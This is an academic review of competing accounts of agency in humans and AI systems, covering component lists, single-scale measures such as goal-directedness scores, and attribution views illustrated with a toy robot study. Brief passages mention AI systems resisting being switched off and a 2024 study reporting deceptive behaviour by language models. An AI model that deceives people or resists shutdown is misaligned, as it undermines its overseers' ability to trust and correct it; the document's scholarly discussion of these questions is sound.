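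Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three dimensions of agency for systems built on large language models (LLMs). Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, trying new approaches when old ones fail. Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and forbid systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for highly agentic systems.

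Boddy and Joseph want a measure of agency that is independent of intelligence, so that a very capable system could still have little agency. By that standard, some of the other lists include components that don't belong. Generality and goal complexity look a lot like measures of intelligence, and Dung expects advanced planning to correlate strongly with intelligence. This is a disagreement about what agency is, so translating one author's terms into another's won't settle it.

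Two lists from 2026 cover humans as well as machines. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) name seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They think a single scale is a poor guide to anything above the most basic agency, so they describe each agent by its profile across these capacities. A sponge larva, for example, can swim towards light and find a place to settle but cannot plan, so its profile is low.

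Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to a chatbot for a month. They analysed the conversations for intention (forming goals), execution (carrying them out), adaptation (adjusting to feedback) and delimitation (limiting what either side may do). They also asked whether each lay with the human, the chatbot or both, so their scheme partly resembles Kockelman's distributed agency.

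### Where the lists agree

The table shows approximate matches between these lists and Enfield's six parts. Autonomy, for instance, usually means freedom from direction by others, whereas Enfield's control means determining whether a behaviour occurs. A conscript marching under orders has a lot of control over his movements but little autonomy.

| List | Control | Composition | Subprehension | Evaluation | Entitlement and obligation | Outside Enfield's six parts |
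|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirbayer and Mische | – | Future projects, present judgement | Future projects, in part | – | – | Past habit |
| Sen, in Alkire's version | Control | – | – | Responsibility, which Alkire sets aside | – | Effective power, pursuit of valued goals, concern for others, worth of goals |
| Duranti's definition | Control over one's behaviour | – | – | Openness to evaluation | – | Effects on others |
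| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | Goal complexity | – | – | – | Efficacy, generality |
| Dung | Autonomy | Goal-directedness, planning | – | – | – | Efficacy, intentionality |
| Boddy and Joseph | Independent operation | Goal persistence | – | – | – | Preference rigidity |
| Chai and Railton | Decision-making, autonomy | Goal-directedness, planning | Expectation, in part | – | – | Representation, learning |
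| Yun and colleagues | Execution | Intention, adaptation | – | – | Delimitation, in part | – |

Most of the lists have counterparts to control and composition. The ability to affect the world also recurs, but Enfield leaves it out of his six parts because he treats causality as a separate element. Past habit, generality, preference rigidity and the worth of a person's goals each appear as a component in only one list.

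The lists cover subprehension much less well. None has a separate component for foreseeing how other people will react, though Emirbayer and Mische include imagining the future and Chai and Railton include expecting outcomes. Chai and Railton come closest when they mention theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, which they place among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. Timaite and Castelle found much the same gap in the definitions from the 1990s.

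Accountability is the omission that matters most to the dispute with Enfield. Of the eight lists, only Duranti's clearly includes it, and his definition covers only evaluation. Sen includes responsibility, but Alkire removes it. Yun and colleagues' delimitation resembles entitlement and obligation where it concerns what each side should or should not do, but it also covers limits that programmers build into the chatbot. Chai and Railton reserve self-regulation by norms for more sophisticated agents, and an agent could do even that alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss who should be liable for what AI agents do, but they treat this as a problem for regulators, not a dimension of agency. Dung deliberately excludes both moral agency and research on when people attribute agency to machines, the latter because superficial features such as appearance strongly influence people's attributions.

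The count of seven lists to one overstates the case against accountability. Five of the lists come from work on AI, where the developer or user is usually held responsible instead of the system itself, so there was little reason to include accountability. Duranti's support for Enfield is also weaker than it looks, because he is a linguistic anthropologist like Kockelman and starts from the same interest in how people respond to one another's speech.

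The lists aren't fully independent, either. Dung takes the definition of planning from the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, which Timaite and Castelle criticised for treating agency as a single scale. Yun and colleagues draw on the same line of work and on Emirbayer and Mische. Boddy and Joseph chose their three dimensions because they thought these appeared most often in the literature, and didn't claim that three were sufficient. If many authors chose this way, a component could become standard simply because a few early papers included it. That control and composition recur is therefore some evidence that they matter, but weaker evidence than if eight lists had included them independently.

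### Is the choice of components arbitrary?

A defender of the single scale can use this variety as an objection. Chemists who break down water all find hydrogen and oxygen, but the eight attempts to divide agency into components produced more than thirty entries, many of which partly overlap. We would expect this if agency had no natural parts and each author divided it as they liked.

Some entries seem to conflict. For Boddy and Joseph, a system has more agency if its preferences stay the same from one task to the next. Dung treats the ability to develop new goals as contributing to a high level of autonomy, citing cats, which acquire new preferences during their lives. A system whose preferences never changed would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The conflict is only partial, since a cat's preferences could stay stable from day to day and still change over the years.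 But anyone who merged the two lists would have to decide when a change of preference increases agency and when it reduces it.

The natural reply is that the lists differ because they answer different questions, which doesn't make them arbitrary. Chai and Railton, who offer their own list, note that definitions of agency vary with the purposes they are introduced for. Alkire wants to know whether poor people can pursue what they value, so she needs to know about their goals and has little use for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise regulators, for whom generality matters because they need to know how many industries a system might affect.

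This reply makes it harder to object to a single scale. Dung points out that an account of agency may aim to capture what agency really is or only to provide a useful concept. If the lists are merely useful, they can all be acceptable at once, but a single scale could be useful too. A bank, for example, may need to know only about a house's price, not about its roof or garden. Someone who defends the lists by appealing to their purposes therefore cannot reject a single scale simply because it misdescribes the nature of agency. She has to show that it serves some purpose badly.

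A list can also serve its purpose badly if it is redundant, meaning that two of its components always rise and fall together. Alkire makes a similar practical point about choosing survey measures, which should not correlate too highly with one another. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of four systems, no system ranks above another on efficacy but below it on goal complexity. Four systems are far too few to show that either component is superfluous, and exceptions are easy to think of, such as an automatic gate, which acts on the physical world but has a trivial goal. But if the pattern held across hundreds of systems, regulators would learn little more from measuring both components than from measuring one.

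Checking for redundancy also helps keep an account from adding dimensions just to be thorough. Dung lists six virtues of a good account, including informativeness, faithfulness to established usage and enough precision to permit empirical study. If informativeness were the only criterion, adding more dimensions would make an account better. But one component can presuppose another without being redundant. Dung holds that the other four dimensions all require at least minimal goal-directedness, yet two systems with the same goal may still differ greatly in how far ahead they plan.

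A list can also fail by omission, if it gives the same description to two agents who differ in the respect we are asking about. The asset surveys fail in this way for Alkire's two farmers. Suppose that two identical self-driving cars operate in countries with different laws, and that the manufacturer is liable for crashes in one country and the owner in the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme would give the cars the same profile. That profile would satisfy an engineer, but it would not help a judge decide whom to hold responsible. Enfield and his critics disagree about whether the missing information is about agency.

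Finally, a list might be complete and free of redundancy and still explain nothing. Layton had this worry about Kockelman's typology, and it applies most clearly to Boddy and Joseph's proposal, which they acknowledge they have yet to test empirically. They hope that measuring rigidity, independence and persistence inside a system will help people control it. If these measurements predicted whether a system would resist being switched off no better than an ordinary test of its abilities, regulators would have no reason to use them for that purpose, however often the three dimensions appear in the literature.

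## The case for a single scale

A defender of a single scale can accept that agency has parts. She can regard planning, control and the rest as different signs of one underlying capacity, and the many lists as rival attempts to describe it. Before Newton, a falling apple and the orbiting moon looked like separate subjects. The biologist Levin (2022) remarks in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that Newton would have missed a powerful unification if he had called one of them "gravity" and the other "shmavity". Similarly, an amoeba's pursuit of food and a politician's pursuit of office perhaps look different only because nobody has yet found what they share.

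A single scale is so far only a hope, but its defenders give four arguments for it: people already compare agents, no sharp line separates agents from other things, the relevant capacities tend to grow together, and lawmakers and researchers need a common way to rank agents.

### Ordinary comparisons

People can see without a theory that an adult has more agency than an infant. They make such comparisons all the time and understand one another, which would be surprising if there were nothing to compare.

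However, an adult is ahead of an infant on almost every proposed component of agency. She plans further into the future, controls her movements better, foresees more of what others will do, and is held accountable for more of what she does. A partial order is therefore enough to rank her above the infant. Only comparisons in which each side is ahead in some respect could support a single scale, and in those cases people hesitate to say which side has more agency. For example, a cat can hunt, climb a fence and look after itself for a week. A one-year-old can do none of this, but she can point at a biscuit on a high shelf and get an adult to fetch it.

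A defender might say that people hesitate because the cat and the child have about the same amount of agency. If they had exactly the same amount, even a small improvement, such as learning to open the kitchen door, would give the cat more agency than the child. Yet most people would probably be as unsure as before. The defender can fairly reply that everyday judgement is too coarse to detect such a small difference. But then everyday judgement offers no evidence for a single scale in the cases where that evidence would matter.

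### No sharp line

Levin thinks it hopeless to look for a line between true agents and things that merely behave like agents. He argues that evolution did not produce parents without any real preferences whose offspring suddenly had them. Each person also develops gradually, from an egg cell that looks like "just chemistry and physics" (Levin 2023, *Bioelectric networks*) to an adult with hopes and dreams. Engineers can also build intermediate cases that nature did not produce. They have already connected animal brains to robots, and Levin imagines a series of hybrids that runs from 95 per cent human and 5 per cent machine to the reverse. He doubts that anyone could name the percentage at which an agent appears.

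This is a strong objection to any threshold view that requires a precise cut-off, but a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. No particular night turns a child into an adult, yet a five-year-old is clearly a child. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to tell the clear cases of agency apart. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The behaviour forms a single pattern because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. Animals may meet this condition to different degrees, but a simple thermostat clearly fails it, because one mechanism explains everything it does without any appeal to "wants".

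Agency could come in degrees all the way down, as Levin claims, and still have more than one dimension. A painter can turn any colour into any other through steps too small to see, but colours differ in hue, brightness and vividness, so nobody can arrange them all on one line from less colour to more. Levin's hybrids would likewise form a smooth series whether agency had one dimension or several.

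Levin writes that the degree of cognition "is not a single parameter", and he rejects the old picture of nature as a ladder with humans at the top. His continuum is therefore a weaker claim than the single-scale view, although the two are easy to confuse because he often draws the continuum as a line.

### Levin's continuum

Levin calls this scale the axis of persuadability. It orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts. One can change a thermostat's behaviour by resetting its target temperature, and needn't know how the device will reach it. An animal responds to rewards and punishments, even if the trainer has no idea how it learns. Humans, at the far end, may change their plans after hearing a good argument. The further along the axis a system is, the less one has to know about its inner workings to influence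 it.

Levin wants experiments to decide where each system belongs on the scale. Researchers have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, a result that may one day also be possible by controlling the birds' individual neurons. He suspects that scientists underestimate how well other systems respond to training. For example, they usually try to change a gene network by altering the genes, but models of such networks can learn from repeated stimuli, so a well-timed series of drug doses might work instead. Experiments can also move a system down the scale, as with a thermos flask, because no theory of what it "knows" about hot and cold drinks improves on thermodynamics.

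*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes persuadability as a "range of techniques" suitable for interacting with a system. These ranges can be ordered on a single scale only if they are nested, so that we can also train any system we can persuade. A dog responds to training but not to argument. Users can argue a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations out of a mistake, but praising it in one conversation won't change how it behaves in the next. For these users, neither the dog nor the chatbot ranks higher. For the chatbot's developers, who can retrain it, the ranges might be nested. Levin accepts that estimates of agency depend on the observer, but defenders of a single scale hoped for a ranking that stays the same across observers.

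Levin also describes a system's place on the axis as the ratio of the prediction and control one gains to the effort and knowledge one puts in. This ratio is a single number, but he adds that it applies to a given way of relating to the system, so each technique has its own.

Levin's other proposal, in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), compares the goals that systems can pursue. He defines the boundary of a self as the limit, in space and time, of the events that the self can measure, model and try to affect. He calls this its cognitive "light cone", after the diagrams in relativity theory that show which events a signal could reach. A bacterium is concerned with the current chemicals around it. A rat remembers more and plans a little, but cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two months. A human can work for the future of the planet. Levin calls the light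 cone a "semi-quantitative metric" for comparing very different agents.

These examples are easy to rank because their goals grow in space and time together, but goals don't have to grow that way. A woman who plants an oak for her grandchildren has a goal that covers a few square metres and a hundred years, while a currency trader may care about events on every continent but only until the market closes. To say whose goal is bigger, we would need to know how many kilometres count as much as a year. In relativity theory, the speed of light converts between space and time, but we have no such conversion for goals.

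There may be more than two dimensions. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes a light cone of physical states, which a system can get into, from a light cone of care, which covers the goals it can have. Levin also thinks that living things solve problems in "spaces" other than the physical one, such as the possible patterns of gene activity. When researchers put flatworms called planaria in a barium solution, the worms' heads burst. The worms then grew new heads that barium didn't harm, by changing the activity of relatively few genes. Planaria would never encounter barium in the wild, so Levin regards this as solving a new problem. If he is right, a flatworm is better than any human at one kind of problem and far worse at most others.

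### Dennett's intentional stance

Levin's axis is closely related to an older idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that the thing will do what its designer built it to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will pursue its goals in light of those beliefs. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer not to take her knight because it would then lose a rook.

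Dennett applies the intentional stance to people and other mammals, clams, thermostats, and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". He thinks the strategy works a little even in the worst of these cases. But he excludes the lectern in his lecture room. We could credit it with a desire to stay where it is and correctly predict that it won't move, but the stance has to give us predictive power we didn't already have.

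He also describes how a thermostat could become more like us by degrees. A simple one has so little contact with the world that its "belief" that the room is too cold would become a belief about water levels if someone attached it to a tank. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to expect a cold December in Winnipeg, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another job it could do unaltered. Eventually we can say that it has beliefs about the heat in this room, although no single addition made the difference.

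People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett insists that how well it works is an objective fact. If so, a defender of the single scale could rank agents by how well it works for each of them. But it can work well in more than one sense. Dennett requires a believer's behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour extremely reliably, but there is very little of it to predict. We can predict thousands of things about a stockbroker, such as that he will try to catch his train and will be annoyed if he misses it, but Dennett admits that we can't predict his exact trades. The thermostat therefore ranks above the broker on reliability but below him on volume.

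Dennett had no need to combine the two, because he wanted to explain what it is to have beliefs, not to rank believers. His language suggests several dimensions. He writes that the thermostat's new abilities add "another dimension" of internal complexity, and in *Kinds of Minds* he describes our minds as "woven from many different strands". Like Levin, he supports the idea that agency comes in degrees, but not the further claim that those degrees fall along a single dimension.

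### A number for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome and so describes the goal. Real agents make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues don't compare the system only with a perfect pursuer of that goal. For every average level of success that is possible, they find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random model avoids assumptions that the goal doesn't justify.) They then pick the model that best predicts the system's actual choices:

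MEG = max over *m* of the average of Σ [ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *m* is one of the models, and *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the system's actual choice *d* when the system observes *s*. There are *n* options, so a random guess would be right with probability 1/*n*. The sum runs over all the decisions in the task, and the average is over the situations and choices that occur when the system behaves as usual.

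Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right. Cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see where it is. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model then gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for this task, and one that moves at random scores 0.

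A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which is an advantage over simpler formulas. A system that cannot affect an outcome scores zero for pursuing it.

MEG is a single scale in that any two scores can be compared. But each score is relative to a goal, so the same mouse may score 0.69 with cheese as the goal and zero with warmth. When the goal is unknown, researchers can take the highest score across a set of candidate goals, but the result then depends on the set. If the set includes the goal of doing exactly what the system does, every system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little by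 measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

The score also depends on the size of the task, because it adds up over decisions. If the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time faces ten such choices in a row, each with a separate piece of cheese, it scores 1.93, nearly three times the score of a perfect mouse that faces only one. We could divide by the number of decisions, but that would be a further choice about what to compare.

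The score also depends on how difficult the task is. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to up to four, the score for reaching it fell, even though the agent behaved optimally each time, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, so a system can score low because it had little opportunity to show any in its surroundings.

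MEG can therefore order two systems that have the same goal in the same task, as a defender of the single scale wants. It doesn't give a general ordering of mice, thermostats and stockbrokers, and it measures only goal-directedness, which MacDermott and colleagues call a key aspect of agency rather than the whole of it.

### Do the capacities grow together?

An earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also based on cause and effect, only separated agents from non-agents. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, built on that definition and, like MacDermott and colleagues, added degrees. But they graded what they call "functional agency" in three respects and did not calculate a number. They rated five systems:

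| System | Choosing actions | Modelling outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive: responds to the current reading | None | None |
| Large language model | Stateful: keeps track of the situation | Association: knows what tends to go with what | Contextual: adjusts to circumstances |
| Self-driving car | Stateful | Intervention: predicts the effects of its actions | Contextual |
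| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric: changes its policy after success or failure |
| Human | Epistemic: acts on flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactual: imagines what might have happened | Reflective: rethinks its way of learning |

Each system in the table rates at least as high as the one above it in every column and higher in at least one, so the partial order ranks all ten pairs without weighting the columns. If agents were generally like this, a single scale would lose very little information. Miehling and colleagues also give a reason to expect some correlation, since a system can hardly choose actions that serve a goal without some model of their effects.

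Still, five illustrations with a few levels each are weak evidence about agents in general. The order is also surprising, because a robotic hand ranks as having more agency than a language model that can write a business plan. This is mainly because the table has no column for the range of tasks a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel included generality, which is the only reason their self-driving car doesn't outrank the chatbots. Whether the capacities grow together therefore depends partly on which ones are included.

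Even a strong correlation among animals might not carry over to machines. Animals share ancestors and face many of the same problems, whereas engineers can develop one capacity and leave out the rest. Levin expects engineers to build beings that we won't understand by comparing them with known species. The more a defender of a single scale relies on his hybrids to argue that there is no sharp line, the less she can rely on correlations found in ordinary animals.

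### One ordering for rules and research

The remaining argument is practical. A regulator who wants stricter rules for more agentic systems has to know which systems those are, and a researcher who thinks AI is becoming more agentic needs a way to compare this year's systems with last year's.

But people sometimes need a single ranking of things that don't vary along a single dimension. Nurses in an emergency department put a man with chest pain and a child with a broken arm in the same queue because doctors can't see everyone at once. The nurses don't have to believe that urgency is a single property that every patient's condition has in some amount. Likewise, an inspector with time to test only ten AI systems could rank them by the harm they might do, without deciding which has the most agency.

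The practical argument influenced AI research through Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Instead of defining agency, they named four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
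- Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

They illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic and do the rest itself.

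Chan and colleagues thus take an intermediate position. They list components, as the multi-component view does, but use the language of a single scale. They give no rule for combining the four components, and their examples suggest that adding them up would be a mistake. Many factory robots, for instance, work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say they have no agency, because they operate only inside a factory and affect only what they are meant to affect, such as the product they are making. Directness of impact apparently counts for little without the other components.

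Chan and colleagues' main claim hardly needs a single scale. If developers keep building systems that score higher on all four characteristics, those systems are "increasingly agentic" on a partial order too. A single scale becomes necessary only when a new system gains on one characteristic and loses on another. Chan and colleagues also leave out half of Enfield's list, since they distinguish agency from responsibility and insist that a system's agency does not relieve humans of their responsibility.

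Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, also writing in 2023, used "agenticness" for the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little supervision. Their position is intermediate for the same reason. A system that handles complex goals under close supervision and one that pursues a simple goal alone are both agentic to some degree, but the definition does not settle which is more agentic.

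Researchers in 2025 kept the language of degrees but seldom relied on a single ordering. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, used the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues and required systems to show "a combination" of them to some significant degree. This rule determined which systems to include but did not rank them. The survey did not need a ranking to report that only 19.4 per cent of the systems disclosed a formal safety policy. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) adopted the term "agenticness" and wrote of "levels of agency", but classified systems on eight separate dimensions.

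Others have moved further from a single degree of agency, as Chai and Railton (2026) did with their profiles. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) wants criminologists to study what AI agents do to one another, and treats their agency as having computational, social and legal dimensions. Engineers might measure the computational dimension by testing a machine, but no test of the machine alone could establish its legal standing.

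## The case that agency is attributed, not possessed

People who hold the attribution view think that agency is more like being a car's legal driver than like steering. Engineers can test how well a car steers, but they can't determine its legal driver by testing, because legislators and courts decide that. If this view is right, it is a mistake to look for agency inside an individual, whether as a single amount or as a list of capacities.

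### Ahearn's objection to measurement

In 2001 Ahearn advised researchers not to describe people as having "more", "less" or even "no" agency, because agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted them to study how societies and cultures shape it in particular times and places. Timaite and Castelle trace her position to anthropologists' work on languages whose grammar lets or even requires speakers to mark how they assess someone's agency. These markers help researchers learn whom or what a community regards as an agent, and in which situations.

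Suppose a fishing boat sinks near each of two villages. People in one village say the captain sank the boat, and people in the other say the sea took it. An anthropologist would want to know why the villagers describe such similar accidents so differently, and what happens to each captain as a result. Giving one captain 6 out of 10 for agency and the other 3 would answer neither question. Timaite and Castelle call turning differences into numbers in this way "commensuration", a term they take from the sociologists Espeland and Stevens. They suspect it comes naturally to AI researchers, who train a model by reducing a single number that measures its errors.

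This is a good reason for anthropologists not to put a number on agency, but a weaker reason to think that there couldn't be one. What counts as wealth also differs between societies. An estimate in dollars leaves out much of what a herder's cattle mean to him, but we can still use it to judge which of two herders is richer. Ahearn's advice also doesn't imply that agency is only attributed, since she defined it as a capacity.

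Attributions can be a matter of degree. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a 2007 survey in which Gray and colleagues showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about their mental faculties. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the psychologists called agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel). A survey like this can show that people perceive more agency in one entity than in another. So someone who holds that agency is only attributed can object to a number only if it is meant to describe the agent apart from anyone's opinion of it.

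### Anything that makes a difference

The sociologist Bruno Latour and others, who developed actor-network theory to study science and technology, also abandoned the search for special properties in individuals. In their theory, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. Latour pointed out that limiting action to humans with intentions would seem to exclude hammers, cats and door closers. He counted a door closer as an actor because it keeps a corridor warm when people forget to shut the door.

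Other scholars have extended this idea to software. Krasmann, writing about algorithms, holds that having agency means making a difference, which requires no consciousness, motives or intention. In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio uses actor-network theory to argue against the usual practice of deciding whether language models are agents by examining their properties.

Latour's view differs from the attribution view, although the two have a common opponent. The door closer keeps the corridor warm even if nobody notices it, so its agency in Latour's sense does not depend on recognition. The two views also lead to different research. Due (2023), in *Assemmethodology*, explains that actor-network theorists follow connections wherever they lead and rely on their own interpretation of what matters. They might trace the door closer to a factory and a fire regulation, whereas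 researchers who study interaction would stay in the corridor and watch whether anyone there treats the device as doing something.

Timaite and Castelle find actor-network theory inadequate because it explains too little about power and accountability. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the humans responsible. The theory also returns to the broadest sense of acting, in which vinegar acts on milk. That sense may be useful for tracing how a technology affects people, but it doesn't help explain how a cat differs from a door closer.

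### Agency as a licence

Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, want to keep the distinction between agents and other things without basing it on inherent qualities. They regard agency as a "socially granted license to issue actions", which an entity acquires in social practices and which others continue to monitor. They want researchers to study how people separate agents from non-agents, and when people start to treat AI systems as agents, rather than ask what agency really is. Their matrix classifies agents by the abilities that people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks, and it can guide empirical studies.

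A licence must come from someone with the standing to grant it. Similarly, Anicker and colleagues hold that not everything can grant agency, just as not everything receives it. A child who scolds a chair for tripping her does not make the chair an agent. But if a bank's staff began to accept orders from a customer's software assistant as they would from the customer, the assistant could do things in the bank that it could not do before. Timaite and Castelle give the real example of California's decisions to grant and later revoke permission for self-driving cars to operate.

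A group can also grant a status without any official procedure. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an incident in a group whose members had built their own AI agents. The group treated generic models as tools but gave personalised agents the standing of social participants, and it enforced this distinction without being asked. One incident shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

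The attribution view has to explain what happens when people disagree. Timaite and Castelle cite a 2024 experiment in which some people who had talked to ChatGPT described it as agent-like in a questionnaire afterwards, while others did not. One could conclude that the chatbot was an agent for some of them and not for others, or that it was not an agent because no one with sufficient authority had accepted it as one. The idea of a licence supports the second conclusion. Timaite and Castelle's claim that agency can vary with the observer supports the first, although they also expect AI agency to make sense only once people consistently hold AI systems accountable or the law does.

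### Six definitions from the 1990s

Timaite and Castelle hold that agency emerges from social interactions. If so, an AI model cannot have it alone, and it makes no sense to talk of a model's "increasing" agency. They add that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that a model can have agency alone, since this belief could shift blame from the developer to the model. They went back to definitions from the 1990s to show how AI researchers came to think of agency as an individual property.

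They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "language agent", examined the most-cited works, and followed citations to earlier and later publications. From these they selected a few definitions they considered exemplary. The grid in which they marked Enfield's six parts also shows whether each definition locates agency in an individual or distributes it among several people or things.

| Definition | Field | What makes something an agent | Location of agency | Parts present |
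|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes (1993) | Software agents | It tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment | Individual | Control, composition |
| Castelfranchi (1994) | Multi-agent systems | Its behaviour is oriented towards a certain state of the world | Individual and distributed | Control, composition, subprehension, obligation |
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | AI | It perceives through sensors and acts through effectors | Individual | Control, composition |
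| Smithers (1995) | Robotics | It takes part in an ongoing interaction with the right dynamics | Individual | Control, composition |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) | AI and multi-agent systems | It is autonomous, sociable, reactive and proactive; in a stronger sense, it also has human-like mental states | Individual | Control, composition |
| Franklin and Graesser (1997) | AI and cognitive science | It senses and acts on its environment over time, following its own agenda | Individual | Control, composition |

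Castelfranchi's definition stands out because he studied how programs deal with one another.

Some of the marks are open to dispute. Wooldridge and Jennings require "social ability", but Timaite and Castelle do not mark their definition as including subprehension. That is reasonable if social ability only means exchanging messages, but a program that cooperates with others presumably needs some idea of how they will react. Smithers makes being an agent the result of an interaction, yet the grid lists his definition as individual because he regards autonomy as belonging to the robot. Because Timaite and Castelle chose exemplary definitions, the grid can't be used to estimate how common each part was in the field as a whole.

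In 1997 Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished two approaches to deciding whether a program is an agent. On the "ascriptive" approach, the same program may be an intelligent agent to one person and not to another. The "descriptive" approach lists the attributes of agents. He reported that many agent researchers found the descriptive approach more acceptable. They had a practical reason to prefer it, since engineers can make a program react to its environment but can't determine how other people will regard it.

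Timaite and Castelle use the same six parts to criticise recent experiments on whether language models deceive people. In one design, researchers tell the model that it wants to achieve something that would involve deception. Timaite and Castelle argue that this instruction treats the model as able to foresee reactions, obliged to follow orders and entitled to carry them out, so it is no surprise that the researchers find deception. In their view, language models are agents, but only for the researchers who treat them as such.

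This objection is too strong. Instructing a model to deceive may presuppose that it can, but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The 2024 study under discussion claimed that newer models, such as GPT-4, behave deceptively. If older models fail given the same instructions, the researchers' assumptions can't explain the difference, because those assumptions were the same for every model.

### One minute with a toy robot

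If agency is a status, researchers should be able to watch people grant and withdraw it. Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022), in *When a Robot Comes to Life*, did this with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with wheels, forklift arms and animated eyes. Six families in Sweden kept a Cozmo at home for one or two weeks and filmed themselves with it. The article analyses 60 seconds from one family's recording, in which a boy in his early teens, Oskar, introduces the robot to his older sister Selma and her boyfriend Niklas. Pelikan and colleagues judged whether the robot had acted by how the people responded. They found five ways of treating it:

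| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Autonomous" agency | Cozmo rolled towards Niklas and said his name, and Niklas answered "yeah, hello" |
| Hybrid agency | Oskar typed a name into the phone app, Cozmo called Selma "Se-ma", and brother and sister laughed |
| Ascribed agency | Cozmo did not respond when Selma offered it a fist bump, and Oskar explained that it didn't want to |
| Potential agency | Niklas held a finger in front of Cozmo's eyes, apparently to see whether it would react |
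| Non-agency | Selma pointed out the little camera on the robot's face |

The changes were very fast. Niklas called Cozmo "it" just before the greeting, answered it as he would a person, and then went straight back to looking at the phone. During the prank, Selma looked at the phone, her brother and the robot, as though all three were involved. Oskar had started the sequence but couldn't fully control how Cozmo pronounced the name, which he joked sounded like the Swedish word for mustard.

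Cozmo's sound designer told the researchers that the team built in mistakes on purpose, so that a real malfunction would seem like part of the robot's character. Oskar explained the missing fist bump in the way the designers had hoped people would.

The episode shows that people can start and stop treating a machine as an agent within seconds, and in several distinct ways. It can't show that agency consists in being treated as an agent, because Pelikan and colleagues assumed from the start that an object has agency only if participants treat it as an agent. A philosopher who thinks agency is a capacity could accept the whole analysis and still say that the family's attitude changed while the robot's agency stayed the same.

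The fist bump is the hardest case for the attribution view. Cozmo may simply have failed to detect Selma's hand. If so, Oskar's explanation was false, and the family briefly treated a robot that was doing nothing as one that was refusing. Pelikan and colleagues compare the family's attitude to a theatre audience's suspension of disbelief, and do not claim that Oskar believed what he said. But a theatre audience knows that the actor playing Hamlet has not really killed anyone, so the comparison seems to imply that there is a fact about Cozmo beyond the family's performance.

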